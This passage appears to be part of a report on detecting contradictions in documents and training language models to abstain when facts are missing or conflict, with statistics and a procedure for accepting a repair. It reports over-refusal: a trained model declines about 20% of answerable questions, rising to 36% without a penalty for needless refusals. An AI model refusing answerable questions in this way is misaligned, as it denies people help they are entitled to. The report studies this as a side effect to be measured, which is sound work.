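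| | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory files flagged, out of 20 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Clean files flagged, out of 980 | 53.9 | 6.9 |
| Total flags | 69.3 | 21.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 69% |

The two models catch almost the same number of contradictions, but GPT-5 mini gives reviewers three times as many files to read. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of contradictory files, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

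$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If half the files were contradictory, 93% of GPT-5 mini's flags would be right, so a balanced test can make a check look far more precise than it will be in use.

Whether 22% is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If each flag leads to one manual check, and the model would otherwise guess the right side of a contradiction half the time, 69 checks with GPT-5 mini prevent about eight wrong answers. The gate then saves money only if a wrong answer costs more than about nine checks. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the threshold is about three checks.

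The 69% is also very uncertain because it depends on a false-flag rate of 0.7%, which comes from only 91 clean files. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate extends to about 5.4%, and at that rate only 22% of Qwen3.7-Plus's flags would be right. The study therefore can't establish which of the two models would waste less of a reviewer's time.

### Feeding the conflicts back

The gate stops the answer, but a system can instead show the model the conflicts and let it answer again. In the second experiment in *ConflictScore*, models used ten Google results per question to answer two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model then labelled which documents supported or contradicted its answer, and answered again with that information. A third condition used only a prompt asking the model to use the evidence carefully.

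| Model | Plain prompt: correct | Careful prompt: correct | Conflict feedback: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The feedback beat the careful prompt by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The effect was clearer on the questions where the method had found a conflict. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of its 171 right ones, while GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 and spoiled 8. The share of spoiled answers is below 3% according to the paper's text, but almost 3.9% for two of the four models in its results table.

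One of the spoiled answers was to the question of whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but it changed its answer after the feedback because several documents described chewing it as illegal too. The method treats every document as equally reliable, so the model can abandon a correct answer when most of the documents are misleading. Having GPT-OSS 20B first rate the documents' trustworthiness raised its accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

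The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the conflict information. The feedback condition gave the model a second attempt, which the careful prompt apparently didn't, and asking the model to reconsider without mentioning the conflict might have helped. Because the model could only choose between two answers, the result doesn't show that feedback makes it tell readers about a conflict.

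This repair takes far more computation than the gate because it compares each claim with each document. When the researchers ran the labelling step with Claude Haiku 4.5 on their 2,293 validation items, it took about six hours, or 9.7 seconds per item. Treating the whole response as one claim takes less computation but is less precise. Giving the model all the documents at once is also faster, but the model then tends to merge or overlook contradictory details.

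### Training the model

Training needs a model whose weights the organisation can change. Activation steering needs similar access, but no retraining. Four recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. They differ in what they reward:

- Liang and colleagues reward the model for declining an unanswerable question, and more for correctly explaining why it can't answer.
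- Tong and colleagues use the scale described earlier, which ranks asking for the missing fact highest.
- Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, reward correct responses and deduct points for reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a missing fact.
- Zhao and colleagues reward an answer according to how far it gets through their six checks on sources.

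| Method | Models trained | Contradictions tested? | Did the gain hold on unfamiliar data? | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Included, but no separate score | Partly | About 20 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning |
| Tong and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B | No separate test | Yes, on two other sets of maths problems | 400 steps on 32 GPUs |
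| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion | No separate test | Not tested for abstention | 45 to 648 GPU hours per model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Yes | Not tested outside one search service | About 29 hours on 32 GPUs for one stage of the reward model |

#### Learning when to decline

Liang and colleagues trained their model on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, and then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small judge model accepted its explanation. On an answerable problem, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for saying "I don't know".

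On the main test, the model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. It both declined and explained the problem correctly in 55.1% of cases, up from 0.6%. It still refused about one in five answerable questions (20.4%, up from 18.8%). Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

The gains were smaller on two benchmarks not used in training. On Abstain-QA, the refusal rate for unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. Most of that increase came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, where the rate rose from 35.8% to 60.6%. The rate on exam questions from MMLU fell slightly. On SelfAware, the refusal rate rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the researchers reported results only for unanswerable questions, so part of the increase could reflect a greater tendency to refuse questions in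 general.

Tong and colleagues trained models on 120,000 problems in which they had removed or altered a necessary fact. On their own benchmark, Qwen3 8B scored 8.7 out of 100 after ordinary training on answerable problems, 48.7 after training to say "I don't know", and 51.7 after training with their method. On two sets of unanswerable maths problems by other researchers, the model scored 51.5 and 46.9 with their method, compared with about 9 on each after ordinary training.

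A model that abstained on every item would score 50, because the scale gives 50 points for abstention, 75 for a conditional answer and 100 for a question. The average therefore doesn't show that the model usually asks or answers conditionally, and most of the improvement over ordinary training could come from abstention. The method also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 2.4 to 4.2 points compared with ordinary training. In a smaller experiment, increasing the share of defective problems from 10% to 50% raised the benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%.

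#### Learning to stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models often notice a missing fact in the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and the model first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. It earns 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and abstains, 0.63 if it abstains after 40 sentences, and 0.13 if it invents a number after 40. If it never mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

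The reasoning became 44% shorter on average. The abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points according to the results section, although the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The new reward's main benefit seems to be efficiency. On the AbstentionBench questions, rewarding only correct responses raised abstention from 69% to 85%, while the new reward raised it to 77%. On subjective questions and questions with false premises, abstention rose from 46% to 73% with the simpler reward and to 61% with the new one. But the new reward better preserved accuracy on answerable questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same benchmarks, so the study can't show whether the improved abstention carries over to new kinds of problems.

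Applying this reward to contradictions would require a change. The judge that finds sentence $k$ looks only for statements that something is missing, so a model might get no credit for stopping after it writes "the file gives two filing statuses".

A model that gets better at abstaining when facts are missing may not get better at abstaining when facts contradict each other. Every model in the tax study abstained less often on contradictions than on missing facts, and none of these three training studies shows that its method would close such a gap.

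#### Learning to handle conflicting sources

The reward model from Zhao and colleagues deals with conflicts directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the six checks and used its 1-to-7 label as the only reward for training Qwen3 8B. They kept the search results fixed, so Qwen3 could improve only how it wrote its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded 512 answers from before and after training, and the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

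| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check, on citations | 186 | 20 |
| Failed the second or third check | 165 | 176 |
| Missed a conflict (fourth check) | 63 | 110 |
| Got past the fourth check | 98 | 206 |

Much of the gain came from the first row. Among answers that passed the citation check, the mean rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. The number of missed conflicts increased because more answers reached the fourth check. The share of those answers that missed a conflict fell from 39% before training to 35% after, a much smaller improvement than the headline result. The counts don't show how many of those answers had conflicting sources.

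The setting was also fairly familiar, because the researchers had used the same 512 questions to build the reward model's training data, although Qwen3 itself hadn't trained on them. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one search service. The reward covers only the use of sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate. If the reward model failed to recognise copied sources, a model could even learn to present them as independent.

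### Deciding whether to accept a repair

A repair can raise the detection rate on the cases that led to it and still fail in use. The following procedure applies to both new prompts and retrained models.

1. **Set the false-flag limit before running the test.** It depends on how common contradictions are and how many false flags the reviewers can tolerate. If at least a share $P$ of the flags must be right, the limit is

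$$f_{\max} = \frac{\pi d\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}$$

If 2% of files contain contradictions, the model detects 75% of them, and at least half of its flags must be right, it can wrongly flag at most about 1.5% of clean files. The tester should also set a minimum detection rate and a maximum loss of accuracy on clean files.

2. **Hold out whole types of contradiction and at least one domain.** Someone who develops a repair on negations and changed amounts in tax files could reserve conflicting deadlines and approval rights, along with all the contract cases. Holding out only individual files isn't enough, because the others may follow the same pattern. In the tax study, a test limited to filing status would have put Qwen3.7-Plus's detection rate at 97%, when it was 30% for dependents.

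3. **Use enough clean files to test the limit.** Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none of the 91 clean tax files, but the interval still reaches 4.1%, so even that result wouldn't establish a rate below 1.5%. With 600 independent clean files, the repair could pass with up to three false flags. The clean set should include exceptions, consistent restatements and rules for separate groups, since these are the cases most likely to cause false flags.

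4. **Run the old and new systems on the same items.** Besides clean and contradictory files, the set needs some with a missing fact, in case the repair has made the model worse at noticing those. The tester should report each held-out type and domain separately, because a good average can hide a type that the repair never catches. Detecting 80 of 100 independent contradictions gives an interval of about 71% to 87%, so a much smaller group can reveal only a serious failure.

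5. **Have people read a sample of the responses.** They should read flagged and unflagged files from every group and check that each flag names the right conflict, that the response tells the reader enough to act on it, and that the model hasn't invented an explanation. Random sampling from live work is a poor way to find misses. In the example of 1,000 files, GPT-5 mini would leave about 931 unflagged, fewer than five of them contradictory, so a sample of 100 would contain half a contradiction on average. Adding known contradictions to copies of live files gives the readers something to find.

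6. **Use the held-out set once.** If the repair fails and the developer studies those failures to improve it, the next version needs a new held-out set. A change of model also calls for a new test, as the police study showed, even if the prompt stays the same.
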